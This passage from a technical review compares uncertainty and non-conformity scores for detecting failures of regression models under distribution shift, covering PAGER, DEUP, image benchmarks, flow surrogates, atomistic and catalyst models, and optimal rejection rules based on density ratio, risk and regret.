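PAGER, the method of Thiagarajan and colleagues, combines an uncertainty estimate with a non-conformity score, both from a single network. To predict the value for an input x, the network takes an anchor r, which is another input from the training data, and the residual x − r. It is trained on each example with many randomly chosen anchors, to predict the true value whichever anchor it gets.

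At a new input, the prediction is the average over K anchors, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation

σ(x) = √( Σ (F([rₖ, x − rₖ]) − μ(x))² / (K − 1) )

where F is the network and μ(x) is the average prediction. For example, suppose the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, with true values 2, 4 and 6, and the new input is 5. If the three anchors lead to predictions of 9, 10 and 11, the average is 10 and the uncertainty is 1. The reasoning is the same as for an ensemble, with anchors in place of members.

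The non-conformity score reverses the roles. The new input becomes the anchor, and the network has to predict the known true values of training examples:

Score 1(x) = max over r of |yᵣ − F([x, r − x])|

In the example, the network receives 5 as the anchor with residuals of −4, −3 and −2, and should return 2, 4 and 6. If it returns 3.5, 4.5 and 6.2, the score is the largest gap, 1.5. In practice, around 100 randomly chosen training examples are enough. The score needs no label for the new input and no separate calibration set.

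The relationship between the score and the error at x is less clear. Anchor and residual always add up to the input whose target the network should predict, so a network could learn to add the two and apply an ordinary regression function g to the sum. Its prediction for x would then be g(x) with every anchor, and the uncertainty would be zero. The reversed predictions would be g(r), which is accurate for training examples, so Score 1 would also be close to zero. Neither signal would reflect the error in g(x), however large it was. The signals work to the extent that real networks fail to learn this solution and deviate from it more on inputs where the error is large.

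Far from the training data, all the reversed predictions may be bad, which makes it hard to separate moderate risk from high risk. Score 2 therefore measures how far one has to move the new input before the network recovers the known values:

Score 2(x) = max over r of ‖x − x̄ᵣ‖

where x̄ᵣ is the input z that minimises

|yᵣ − F([z, r − z])| + λR(z)

The term R(z) keeps the moved input realistic. It uses an autoencoder A, also trained with anchors, which should be able to rebuild z with x as the anchor and x with z as the anchor:

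R(z) = ‖z − A([x, z − x])‖ + ‖x − A([z, x − z])‖

The constant λ sets the weight of this term. The paper's algorithm differs slightly from the formula because it finds one moved input that fits a group of training examples on average. Score 2 is also much slower than Score 1, taking 40.9 seconds for 1,000 inputs compared with 1.55 seconds. DEUP took 18.2 seconds and Data-SUITE took 29.8 seconds for the same number of inputs.

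### From two scores to four risk levels

PAGER then ranks a batch of test inputs by each score. The lowest quarter counts as low, the middle half as moderate and the highest quarter as high. The two ranks together determine the risk level:

| Uncertainty | Low or moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | In-distribution | Low risk |
| Moderate | Low risk | Moderate risk |
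| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

Inputs rated moderate-risk or high-risk get a warning. These include every input with high uncertainty and none with low uncertainty. Non-conformity affects whether an input gets a warning only in the middle half of the batch by uncertainty. An input on which the network is confidently wrong therefore gets no warning if its uncertainty is in the lowest quarter, however high its non-conformity.

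Because the bins are quantiles of the batch, the number of warnings hardly depends on how unfamiliar the inputs are. PAGER flags the quarter of the batch with the highest uncertainty. If a quarter of the moderately uncertain inputs also have high non-conformity, it flags another eighth, or 37.5% in total, even when the batch has no shift. In a batch made up entirely of unfamiliar inputs, it would still pass 62.5% and label almost a fifth of the batch as in-distribution. Thiagarajan and colleagues assume that a typical batch contains both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and argue that the levels still rank the inputs by risk when it doesn't. Users who need an alarm for single inputs would have to fix the cutoffs in advance.

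### What the metrics count

Thiagarajan and colleagues treat inputs in the two lower levels as passed and inputs in the two upper levels as flagged. The missed-failure rate is the share of passed inputs whose errors are among the largest 20% in the test set. The false-alarm rate is the share of flagged inputs whose errors are among the smallest 20%. Flagging inputs at random would give 20% for both rates.

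The figures for Kinematics, a simulated robot arm dataset, fit a test set of 200 inputs with 75 flagged and 125 passed. The 40 inputs with the largest errors count as failures. PAGER's missed-failure rate, the share of passed inputs that are failures, is 6.4%, so it missed 8 failures and caught 32. DEUP, at 17.6%, caught 18, and Data-SUITE, at 18.4%, caught 17. Flagging 75 inputs at random would catch 15 on average.

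These metrics do not use an error tolerance. The largest fifth of the errors count as failures even if all of them are harmless. With 75 warnings and 40 failures, at least 35 warnings must be for inputs that are not failures, but these count as false alarms only if the inputs' errors are in the smallest fifth.

Two further metrics measure the overlap between neighbouring levels. One divides the 90th percentile of errors in the in-distribution level by the 10th percentile of errors in the low-risk level, so a lower value means less overlap.

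### PAGER against DEUP and Data-SUITE

The tests cover ten tabular data sets with between 2 and about 32,000 features, and three image tasks: counting cells, estimating the angle of a chair and estimating how far a CIFAR-10 photograph has been rotated. To create a shift, the researchers usually withheld part of the range of target values from training. For tabular data, the "gaps" setting excluded targets between the 30th and 60th percentiles, and the "tails" setting excluded those above the 70th. The test data covered the whole range.

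The table gives a selection of the tabular results. Each cell has the missed-failure rate first and the false-alarm rate second, in percent:

| Test | DEUP | Data-SUITE | PAGER, Score 1 | PAGER, Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy function, gaps | 9.3 / 10.0 | 19.7 / 15.3 | 10.9 / 5.0 | 10.7 / 4.2 |
| Kinematics, gaps | 17.6 / 18.7 | 18.4 / 10.7 | 6.4 / 12.0 | 6.4 / 10.7 |
| Aircraft ailerons, gaps | 14.4 / 16.0 | 11.2 / 8.0 | 0.9 / 4.0 | 1.2 / 1.3 |
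| Camel function, tails | 10.5 / 9.5 | 3.8 / 3.8 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 1.7 |
| Puma robot arm, tails | 16.8 / 14.7 | 22.4 / 26.7 | 8.8 / 13.3 | 10.4 / 12.2 |
| Boston housing, tails | 2.1 / 8.8 | 17.9 / 19.3 | 1.1 / 3.5 | 2.3 / 4.3 |
| Drug–target interactions, other period | 16.5 / 19.7 | 29.2 / 30.9 | 9.3 / 9.9 | 10.1 / 10.3 |

The shift in the last row is real, because the test data come from a different period of observation. On the six data sets with 2 to 39 features, PAGER with Score 1 missed fewer failures than DEUP in 11 of 12 tests and fewer than Data-SUITE in all 12. It also had lower rates than DEUP on the cell and chair images.

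Of the two older methods, DEUP missed fewer failures than Data-SUITE in 12 of the 16 tabular tests, but it missed nearly three times as many on the Camel function with a missing tail. Data-SUITE was worse than random flagging on the Puma arm and the drug data. However, it was built to find odd records within the training distribution, while these tests measure how well it finds errors in a range that training left out.

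DEUP learns from errors, so its results depend on the calibration data. On the CIFAR-10 rotation task, calibration data cut its missed-failure rate from 14.90% to 4.64%. Much of PAGER's advantage may therefore apply only where such data are missing. Its remaining advantage on this task is hard to determine because the published paper gives two different sets of figures for PAGER and doesn't state which withheld range or score either set refers to.

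A network trained without targets above the 70th percentile will tend to predict too low when the true value is above that level, so many of the largest errors fall in the withheld range. Where the noise is large, withholding high targets also changes the distribution of true values at familiar inputs, which is a concept shift as well as a covariate shift. The results are therefore better evidence about missing target ranges than about other shifts, such as a new sensor or hospital.

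### What each part of PAGER contributes

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested each signal alone on four functions of one variable. They conclude that non-conformity alone keeps false alarms reasonably low but doesn't reduce missed failures. However, the labels of these two metrics seem to be swapped in their ablation results. The same numbers for DEUP appear under the opposite labels in the main results for these functions, and several of PAGER's percentages are possible only as shares of the inputs that passed. With the labels corrected, the averages over the four functions are:

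| Signal | Missed failures (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-conformity alone | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| Anchor uncertainty alone | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| DEUP | 14.1 | 7.5 |
| Both signals (PAGER, Score 1) | 4.9 | 3.5 |

Non-conformity alone missed fewer failures than uncertainty alone on three of the four functions, but raised almost twice as many false alarms. Combining the two signals still reduced both missed failures and false alarms, which is the best evidence for PAGER's design. The improvement is less consistent when the training data are flawed. After the researchers added noise to a quarter of the training inputs, DEUP missed no more failures than PAGER on two of the four functions, though it raised more false alarms.

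Score 2 improves on Score 1 less than the paper suggests. Thiagarajan and colleagues report that it lowers missed failures and false alarms, but in the 12 tests with 2 to 39 features, it missed more failures than Score 1 in seven, fewer in three and the same number in two. In most of these tests it separated neighbouring risk levels more cleanly, which was its purpose. However, it takes about 26 times as long to compute and offers little benefit to a user who only needs a yes-or-no warning.

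The paper's central claim is that epistemic uncertainty is "necessary but insufficient" for describing failures. These results and the errors that ensemble members share both give good support for "insufficient". "Necessary" is too strong if it means that a detector can't work without an uncertainty estimate, because non-conformity alone missed fewer failures than uncertainty alone, and in the house-number test, DEUP without any variance input correlated more strongly with the loss than a deep ensemble did. It is also wrong if it means that every failure comes with high uncertainty, since a model can be confidently wrong. In PAGER, uncertainty is necessary for a warning only because the risk table requires it.

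### Many signals and one labelled turbine

A newer system learns the combination from data instead of fixing it in a table. Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, predict the nitrogen oxide emissions of 57 gas turbines, only one of which has emissions measurements. They use an ensemble of recurrent networks, which process sequences of sensor readings. Each network also outputs a confidence value between 0 and 1, trained to match exp(−error/5), so it should be close to 1 when the error is small.

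A boosted-tree model then predicts the absolute error from four signals: total uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty, confidence, and the distance between the network's internal representation of the input and the centre of the training data. This is DEUP's second model with more inputs and without the subtraction of noise. The system converts the predicted error into a trust score from 0 to 100 and lists reasons for a low score, such as disagreement between the networks.

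On the labelled turbine, confidence was informative. The mean error was 0.202 over all predictions and 0.070 at an acceptance rate of 10%. The trust levels were in the right order too, but few of the labelled examples had less than high trust:

| Trust level | Labelled examples | Mean error | Mean distance | Unlabelled examples | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,401 | 0.22 | 5.5 | 111,652 | 6.1 |
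| Medium | 68 | 0.77 | 7.5 | 128,825 | 6.9 |
| Low | 4 | 1.11 | 8.9 | 9,346 | 6.0 |

On the other turbines, 55% of the predictions had medium or low trust, compared with 1% on the labelled one, so the system does respond to the change of turbine. Low-trust predictions on the other turbines were on average slightly closer to the training data than high-trust ones, so distance can't be the only reason for this response. Potts and colleagues take this as a sign that distance alone isn't enough. They may be right, but without emissions measurements from those turbines, nobody can check whether the low-trust predictions were worse.

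The trust score may not mean the same thing on another turbine, for several reasons. Its evidence about bad predictions comes from one turbine, where almost all predictions were good, and boosted trees can hardly predict errors larger than those in their training data. The networks also receive a learned code for each turbine, and the part that predicts emissions has been trained with only one of these codes. Even the high-trust predictions on the unlabelled turbines had an average predicted standard deviation of 0.66, about twice the 0.32 on the labelled turbine. Potts and colleagues therefore describe the score as an estimate of reliability, and plan to validate it when measurements from more turbines become available.

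## Tests on real distribution shifts

Gustafsson and colleagues assembled a benchmark that, unlike most of the gas turbine data, includes true values for the shifted inputs. It has eight image regression tasks, or twelve data sets counting variants, each with 6,592 to 20,614 training images.

Six of the tasks use real images. In one, a network learns to estimate the volume of the heart's left ventricle from ultrasound images taken at the end of a contraction, when the ventricle is small. The test images are taken just before a contraction, when it is large. In other tasks, the test images are satellite images from new countries, skin images from Australia after training on Austrian ones, or tissue samples from a different hospital. The two synthetic tasks are counting cells and estimating the angle of a chair. Each has one version without a shift and two in which the training images cover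 only part of the range of true values.

### Intervals meant to contain 90% of true values

Five of the ten methods give an interval for every image. They are conformal prediction with a fixed width, an ensemble of five ordinary networks, a mean-and-variance network, an ensemble of five such networks, and quantile regression. Before the test, Gustafsson and colleagues widened or narrowed each method's intervals by a constant amount, so that coverage was exactly 90% on held-out images from the training source. Interval coverage on the test images, in percent, was:

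| Task and shift | Conformal | Ensemble | Mean-and-variance network | Mean-and-variance ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count, no shift | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cell count, new high and low counts | 55 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 52 |
| Chair angle, middle third new | 66 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| Household wealth, new countries | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
| Heart volume, other phase of the heartbeat | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
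| Skin lesion size, Austria to Australia | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| Area of cell nuclei, new hospital | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
| Area of buildings, US cities to rural Austria | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

All five methods did well without a shift, but none reached 90% coverage on any real task. Coverage was 87–89% on the sixth real task, measuring brain tumours, which has little shift because its test images come from a random split of the scans. The conformal guarantee requires exchangeable data, so these failures don't contradict it.

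The averages understate how badly the intervals did on unfamiliar images. In the shifted cell task, the training counts run from 50 to 150 and the test counts from 1 to 200. If the test counts are evenly spread, half the test images are in the familiar range. With 90% coverage, those images would account for 45 of the mean-and-variance network's 54 percentage points of total coverage. Coverage on the unfamiliar counts would then be about 19%.

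The two ensembles came closest to 90% coverage. Over the six real tasks, the ordinary ensemble fell 10 points short on average and the mean-and-variance ensemble 11, while the other three methods fell about 14 points short. Without the cell-nuclei task, the order of the ensembles reverses, with the mean-and-variance ensemble 6.7 points short and the ordinary one 10.5. On the nuclei, the single mean-and-variance network covered far fewer true values than conformal prediction did, although its intervals on held-out images from the training source were 22% wider on average. Gustafsson and colleagues don't know why. One plausible cause is that the network predicted too small a variance on the new hospital's images.

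### Scores from the network's own features

The other five methods can decline to predict. They accept an image only if its score is below a threshold, set so that 95% of held-out images from the training source are accepted. Predicted variance and ensemble disagreement are simple scores. The two more complex scores use features, the 512 numbers the network computes from an image before its last layers turn them into a prediction.

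The Gaussian-mixture score is calculated by fitting four multivariate normal distributions to the features of the training images and computing their combined density at the features of the new image. A low density is a warning. The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance between the new image and the ten most similar training images, based on the angle between their feature vectors.

Neither score measures data quality alone, because training on the target has shaped the features. This can prevent false alarms. A network that estimates flat prices gains little accuracy by keeping information about unimportant fields, so odd values in those fields should barely change its features.

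The table shows what happened when each score filtered the predictions of the single mean-and-variance network. Each cell gives the acceptance rate first and the interval coverage among accepted images second, in percent:

| Task | Coverage without rejection | Mixture density | Nearest neighbours | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count, no shift | 90 | 95 / 91 | 95 / 90 | 96 / 90 |
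| Cell count, new high and low counts | 54 | 54 / 89 | 57 / 86 | 69 / 69 |
| Chair angle, middle third new | 69 | 65 / 91 | 67 / 91 | 98 / 69 |
| Household wealth | 84 | 94 / 85 | 93 / 85 | 93 / 85 |
| Heart volume | 73 | 71 / 75 | 91 / 74 | 69 / 75 |
| Skin lesion size | 80 | 85 / 82 | 93 / 81 | 78 / 80 |
| Area of cell nuclei | 59 | 91 / 60 | 85 / 61 | 100 / 59 |
| Area of buildings | 70 | 65 / 77 | 84 / 65 | 71 / 73 |

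On the shifted synthetic tasks, the mixture density rejected the images whose predictions were unreliable. The averages imply that, for the shifted cell counts, the prediction intervals contained the true value for about 14% of rejected images. Predicted variance gave almost no warning on the chairs, where it accepted 98% of the images although a third of the angles were absent from the training data.

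The results on real images were much weaker. On the heart images, the mixture density rejected 29% of the images, but coverage among those would have been about 68%, close to the 75% among the accepted ones. On the building images, the nearest-neighbour score lowered coverage, because roughly 95% of the intervals it rejected would have contained the true value. Some of these rejections may still have been useful, since a very wide interval can contain the true value even when the prediction is far off.

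Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need better density models, but do not explain why results differ between the real and synthetic tasks. The make-up of the test sets may also matter. About half the images in the shifted cell task resemble the training images, so a detector only has to separate those from the rest. In the heart and building tasks, every image comes from the new source, so there may be no familiar subset to separate.

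Over all twelve data sets, the mixture density combined with the mean-and-variance ensemble came closest to 90% coverage but had the lowest acceptance rate of the five selective methods. On the six real tasks, its coverage fell short of 90% by 10.5 points on average, and it rejected 17% of the images. The ordinary ensemble fell short by 10.2 points and rejected none.

### Feature collapse

A network can learn to discard much of its input if the rest is enough to do well on the training data. It may then give unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, a problem known as feature collapse. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) describe this problem and compare the remedies in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*.

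Importance weights and learned features can both prevent a score from detecting that a model is being applied in another city. If a network's features depend only on floor area, flats of the same size get identical features wherever they are. A better density model would not help, because it would still receive identical inputs for those flats.

One remedy, distance awareness, constrains the network so that distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

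a · d(x, x′) ≤ d(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ b · d(x, x′)

Here g(x) stands for the features, and a and b are positive constants. With a = 0.5, two inputs at a distance of 10 must have features at least 5 apart, so they can't collapse onto each other. In practice, researchers penalise the network's gradients or use spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Another remedy is to make the features informative, for example by requiring that a second network can rebuild the input from them.

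Both remedies give up some of the benefit of learned features. If the features must preserve distances between images, a harmless change in the background may shift them as much as a change that matters. Postels and colleagues found that methods with these remedies detected out-of-distribution images well, but that their uncertainty estimates predicted accuracy poorly as images became more corrupted or conditions changed. They tested the methods on classification and on labelling each pixel of an image, not on regression. Gustafsson and colleagues added spectral normalisation to their mixture-density method and saw no significant improvement, so either collapse was not the main problem there or spectral normalisation didn't prevent it.

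### Surrogate models of flow

The problem also affects Gaussian processes that take learned features as their input. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) point out that the uncertainty of such a process need not rise for unfamiliar shapes if their features resemble those of training shapes. They used a Gaussian process of this kind in a surrogate model, a network that replaces a computationally intensive simulation, to predict air pressure and friction on the surface of a car.

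The training set contained only fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The tests used 100 fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estate cars. The features did respond in this case. The uncertainty was concentrated around the rear of the car, where the shapes differ, and was strongest for estates. The relative error in pressure was 0.225 for fastbacks, 0.232 for notchbacks and 0.278 for estates. The model was therefore almost as accurate on notchbacks, a new body style, as on fastbacks, so a detector that flagged every notchback would mostly raise false alarms.

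A single score per car can also hide differences between outputs. In the same study, a deep ensemble's pressure error rose from 0.208 on fastbacks to 0.280 on estates, but its error for the vertical component of friction rose only from 0.203 to 0.214.

Ebert and colleagues trained their flow surrogate on the wake behind a cylinder and tested it on three increasingly severe shifts. These were the same wake in a region where the vortices are dying out, the simple flow between two plates (called Couette flow), and random numbers. The AUROC for telling each of these from familiar flow was:

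| Method | Dying vortices | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential regression | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |

The Laplace approximation, applied here to at most 30 weights in the last layer, failed in an unusual way. An AUROC of 0.004 means that it separated Couette flow from familiar flow almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, so an alarm for high uncertainty would pass nearly all of it. (The paper's text gives the value as about 0.04.)

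The ensemble succeeded on the part of the surrogate that compresses and rebuilds the flow. But when Ebert and colleagues added recurrent networks to predict the next time step, its AUROC fell to 0.541 for dying vortices and 0.574 for Couette flow, while the Gaussian process stayed at 1.000. They had trained all the recurrent networks on the features of one compression network and then paired them with other compression networks. This mismatch probably made the ensemble's members disagree on familiar flows too.

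These figures measure detection of unfamiliar flow, not of error, and Ebert and colleagues warn that a Gaussian process may flag flows that the surrogate predicts well. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared uncertainty with error outside the training region. A Gaussian process made the most accurate predictions, followed by a deep ensemble, but the ensemble had the better negative log-likelihood. The study concludes that the Gaussian process gave inaccurate uncertainty more often. However, negative log-likelihood is an average, so a few badly overconfident predictions could also explain the result. In either case, a Gaussian process can make accurate mean predictions and still give a wrong estimate of how quickly errors grow with distance from the training data.

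### Energies and forces between atoms

Models of atoms suit such tests because quantum calculations can supply reference values for almost any arrangement. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained networks on 4,344 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. They built four ensembles of 100 members each: one from resampled data, one from dropout, one from different starting weights, and one from snapshots of a single network at different stages of training.

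On held-out arrangements of the same kind, the average spread was mostly similar to the average error. The researchers then stretched and compressed each crystal by up to 10%. Near the normal size, the predictions for graphene and graphite were accurate, and the true energies lay within one standard deviation of the ensemble average. At larger distortions, the errors often grew faster than the spread, which in some cases levelled off or shrank.

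Diamond was the worst case. Most true energies were more than one predicted standard deviation from the prediction, whereas only about a third would be if the errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation. When the crystal was stretched, all four ensembles predicted with low uncertainty that the energy would level off, although the true energy keeps rising.

The training data included 759 arrangements of diamond, all from simulations of vibrating atoms at 300 to 900 kelvin. But when Kurniawan and colleagues plotted the numbers that describe each atom's surroundings, the diamonds in the stretching test hardly overlapped with the training data. These numbers are fixed inputs, so training can't make them collapse. A distance score based on them might have given the warning that the ensembles didn't, but the study didn't include one.

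Fonea, Peles and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Models in Atomistic Simulations*, changed the temperature. They trained ensembles of 25 networks to predict the forces on atoms in sodium or aluminium at 300 or 2,000 kelvin, and tested each ensemble at both temperatures. They measured the raw spread of the predictions and a relative spread, which divides the raw spread by the average size of the predicted forces. The results for sodium were as follows, with the error and the raw spread in electronvolts per ångström:

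| Trained at | Tested at | Mean error | Relative error | Raw spread | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 300 K | 0.005 | 0.279 | 0.002 | 0.071 |
| 300 K | 2,000 K | 0.045 | 0.415 | 0.009 | 0.107 |
| 2,000 K | 2,000 K | 0.011 | 0.248 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| 2,000 K | 300 K | 0.006 | 0.323 | 0.005 | 0.167 |

The raw spread ranked these four combinations in the same order as their mean errors, and did the same for aluminium. But it failed to flag cold sodium as unfamiliar to the ensemble trained on hot sodium. The forces in the cold metal are smaller, so both the spread and the error fell. A user with a fixed tolerance for force error would be right to accept these predictions.

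The relative spread detected the change between cold and hot sodium in both directions. With a threshold of 0.087, which nearly all familiar data stayed below, it flagged 99% of the hot data for the ensemble trained on cold sodium and all of the cold data for the one trained on hot sodium. But it was a poor guide to error. It was highest for the hot-trained ensemble on cold sodium, where the mean error was only 0.006 and even the relative error was lower than for the cold-trained ensemble on hot sodium.

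The raw spread also grew much less than the error. Tangsali and colleagues define a growth ratio as the factor by which uncertainty grows under a shift divided by the factor by which the error grows. For the cold-trained ensembles, the ratio based on mean errors is about 0.5 for sodium and 0.56 for aluminium, since the spread rose by a factor of about 4.5 while the error rose eight- or ninefold. This rise in spread is enough for an alarm, but intervals scaled on the cold data would be much too narrow on the hot data.

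The relative spread was better at locating a problem within one sample. Fonea and colleagues trained an ensemble on the interior of aluminium and tested it on thin slabs of the metal. Both the relative spread and the error rose sharply for the atoms at the two surfaces, which have neighbours on only one side.

### Catalysts and a shared shift in the labels

Hill, Ruiz-Escudero and Montemore (2026), in *Few-Shot Ensemble Learning for Catalysis and Application to Trimetallics for Oxygen Reduction*, used five published models with different architectures, all trained on the same large collection of simulated catalysts. The models predict how strongly an atom or molecule binds to a surface. The table compares their typical error with their average spread before any correction, in electronvolts. For the first three data sets, it leaves out one model whose graphene predictions were impossibly large:

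| New data | Typical error | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| OH on alloys of two metals | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Hydrogen on metals with isolated foreign atoms | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| Graphene with single metal atoms | 2.061 | 0.832 |
| OH on alloys of three metals, to be screened | unknown | 0.106 |

The ensemble gave a clear warning for graphene, which is chemically very different from the metal surfaces in the training data. It gave almost no warning for OH on two-metal alloys, where the error was three times as large as for hydrogen but the spread was only slightly higher.

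For OH, the models ranked the alloys well but shared a large bias. Hill and colleagues attribute it mainly to the reference values, which came from quantum calculations with different settings from those used for the training data. The bias disappeared in a control test that used the same settings for both. The difference in settings is a concept shift, because similar surfaces have different "true" values in the two datasets.

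With all five models, the typical error for OH was 0.505, but the scatter around the best straight line through the results was only 0.140, close to the average spread. The line removes about 92% of the squared error. The spread was therefore a fair estimate of the scatter, but it reflected almost none of the error that the line removes.

A few new labels corrected most of the bias. Hill and colleagues shifted each model's predictions by its average error on the labelled examples. One label cut the typical error for OH to about 0.2 on average, and a typical set of five cut it to 0.148. For hydrogen, where the models' biases differed, one label made the ensemble slightly worse on average, and the error fell only with more labels.

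Hill and colleagues took the low spread on the three-metal alloys as a sign that the models would be reliable there. This is weak evidence because the spread was nearly as low for OH on two-metal alloys. However, their search corrected for bias, starting with a calculation for platinum. Of the first three alloys it proposed, one was unusable because the OH moved to another site, one missed the target range and one fell within it.

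### When the signals worked

Larger shifts usually reduced coverage more, but their size is hard to judge in advance. Coverage fell each time Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of cell counts in the test set. For the building task, they replaced rural Austria in the test set with Vienna or with Kitsap County in Washington State, either of which might seem closer to the American cities in the training data, but coverage showed no clear trend. On most tasks, the increase in error from old to new images was a better guide to the loss of coverage, but measuring it requires labels.

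A large shift also doesn't guarantee a large signal. Disagreement was about six times as high for graphene as for OH on two-metal alloys, but it stayed low for stretched diamond. The signal was useful only when it responded to the change that caused the errors. In some cases, no measure of distance can do this. In the car-crash simulations that Tangsali and colleagues also studied, the test designs have part thicknesses within the training range, and the hardest designs to predict are not necessarily the most unusual.

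Setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass limits false alarms on those images, but it doesn't limit missed failures on new ones. A threshold that works for one problem also may not work for a similar one. Fonea and colleagues used a threshold of 0.087 for sodium but needed about 0.12 for aluminium. On hot sodium, the cold-trained ensemble had an average relative spread of 0.107, so the aluminium threshold would have passed much of the data that the sodium threshold flagged.

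## Detecting strangeness, error and avoidable error call for different scores

Some of these tests measured how well a method recognises unfamiliar inputs, and others how well it finds large errors. Paplhám and colleagues show that these tasks need different scores even when everything about the data is known. The best score is a ratio of two densities for recognising unfamiliar inputs, the risk for avoiding error, and the regret for avoiding reducible error.

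### The best rule for each task

Suppose a detector may flag at most 5% of familiar inputs. Flagging one kind of input uses up this allowance in proportion to how common that kind is among familiar inputs, and catches unfamiliar inputs in proportion to how common it is among those. The detector should therefore start with the inputs that have the highest ratio

p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

where p_ood is the density of unfamiliar inputs and p_id the density of familiar ones. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. For example, suppose tin roofs appear in 1% of the training images and 10% of the new ones, and thatched roofs in 0.1% and 0.5%. The ratio is 10 for tin and 5 for thatch, so the detector should flag tin roofs first, although thatch is rarer in the training data.

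The ratio doesn't depend on the true values, the loss or the model. Even if a model learned to estimate wealth perfectly for tin-roofed homes, the best OOD detector would still flag those homes first.

The ratio does depend on the unfamiliar inputs, which users often have not seen in advance. Using a score based only on the training density amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly, and what counts as even depends on how the inputs are measured. Suppose the floor areas x of the training flats, in hundreds of square metres, lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. Small flats are then rare. But x² has a constant density, so a density score computed from x² would be the same for all the flats. The ratio is the same for x and x², because the change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor at each floor area.

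To minimize average risk at a given acceptance rate, a detector should accept every input whose risk is below some threshold. If it accepted one input and rejected another with lower risk, swapping the two would lower the average risk without changing the acceptance rate. By the same argument, a detector meant to avoid reducible error should accept every input whose regret is below some threshold.

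The choice between risk and regret depends on what happens to rejected inputs. If each rejection carries a fixed penalty, the user should reject an input when its risk exceeds that penalty. If rejected inputs instead go to an ideal predictor, with a penalty for each use, the user should reject an input only when its regret exceeds the penalty, because even an ideal predictor can't remove the noise. An engineer who can replace a surrogate's prediction with a full simulation is close to this second situation.

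### Limits on both risk and regret

A user may want to limit both quantities. Suppose the average risk of the accepted inputs must be at most r and their average regret at most γ. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the rule with the highest acceptance rate accepts an input when

(1 − λ) × aleatoric part + λ × regret ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some weight λ between ½ and 1. The theorem assumes that the average risk and regret are finite and that ties in the weighted sum have zero probability.

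The proof turns the two limits into prices. Let ρ be the acceptance rate of the best rule. Counted over all inputs, with rejected ones contributing nothing, its risk is at most rρ and its regret at most γρ. No other rule can accept more inputs within these totals, because its averages would then be lower and it would beat the best rule under the original limits. Totals are easier to handle than averages because each input adds to them separately. One can therefore charge a price p per unit of risk and q per unit of regret, with neither price negative, and accept an input when its charge is at most 1:

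p × (aleatoric part + regret) + q × regret ≤ 1

Dividing by 2p + q gives the theorem's rule, with λ = (p + q)/(2p + q). If only the limit on risk matters, then q is zero and λ is ½, so the rule orders inputs by risk. If only the limit on regret matters, p is zero and λ is 1. Regret never gets less weight than noise because it counts towards both limits.

For example, suppose under squared loss one face has an aleatoric part of 16 and a regret of 1, while another has 2 and 9. The risks are 17 and 11, so the risk rule rejects the first face before the second. The regret rule rejects the second face first. With λ = ⅔ the weighted sums are 6 and 6.7, so the weighted rule also rejects the second face first. The order changes at λ = 7/11, or about 0.64.

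The theorem applies to the true components, but combining estimates of them has so far helped little. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method's best weighted sum of estimates fell short of the optimum, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. On the age data, the median shortfall was 0.27, and combining the estimates reduced it by a median of only 3% compared with the method's best single estimate. On two classification data sets where risk and regret clearly ordered the inputs differently, the reductions were just 4% and 9%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the weights using the test data.

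### One curve, different rejected regions

To compare the rules under full knowledge, Paplhám and colleagues built a regression problem from a variant of the sine function that Jiménez and colleagues used. The inputs run from 0.01 to 1, and three regions matter:

- On the left, the curve oscillates fast and has little noise.
- Around x = 0.4, the training density drops to 2% of its normal level.
- On the right, the noise is large. Its variance is 4x⁴ + 0.001, which is about 1.6 at x = 0.8.

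They fitted a regression to 50 training points and let each rule reject a fifth of the inputs, assuming that inputs in use are spread evenly over the range. The risk rule rejected the noisy region on the right. The density-ratio rule rejected the regions with few training points, such as the gap around 0.4. The regret rule rejected the places where the fitted curve was furthest from the true one. The fast oscillations below x = 0.25 are an obvious place for a poor fit, because on average only about three of the 50 training points fall there.

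Two rules that each reject a fifth of the inputs at random would share about 20% of their rejections. Based on the overlaps in the paper, the risk and regret rules shared about 41%, so the fitted curve was evidently also far off in parts of the noisy region. The risk and density-ratio rules shared about 2% at most. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably increase the average error of the accepted predictions here, because it would reject almost none of the noisy inputs.

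### Fourteen methods ranked by each task

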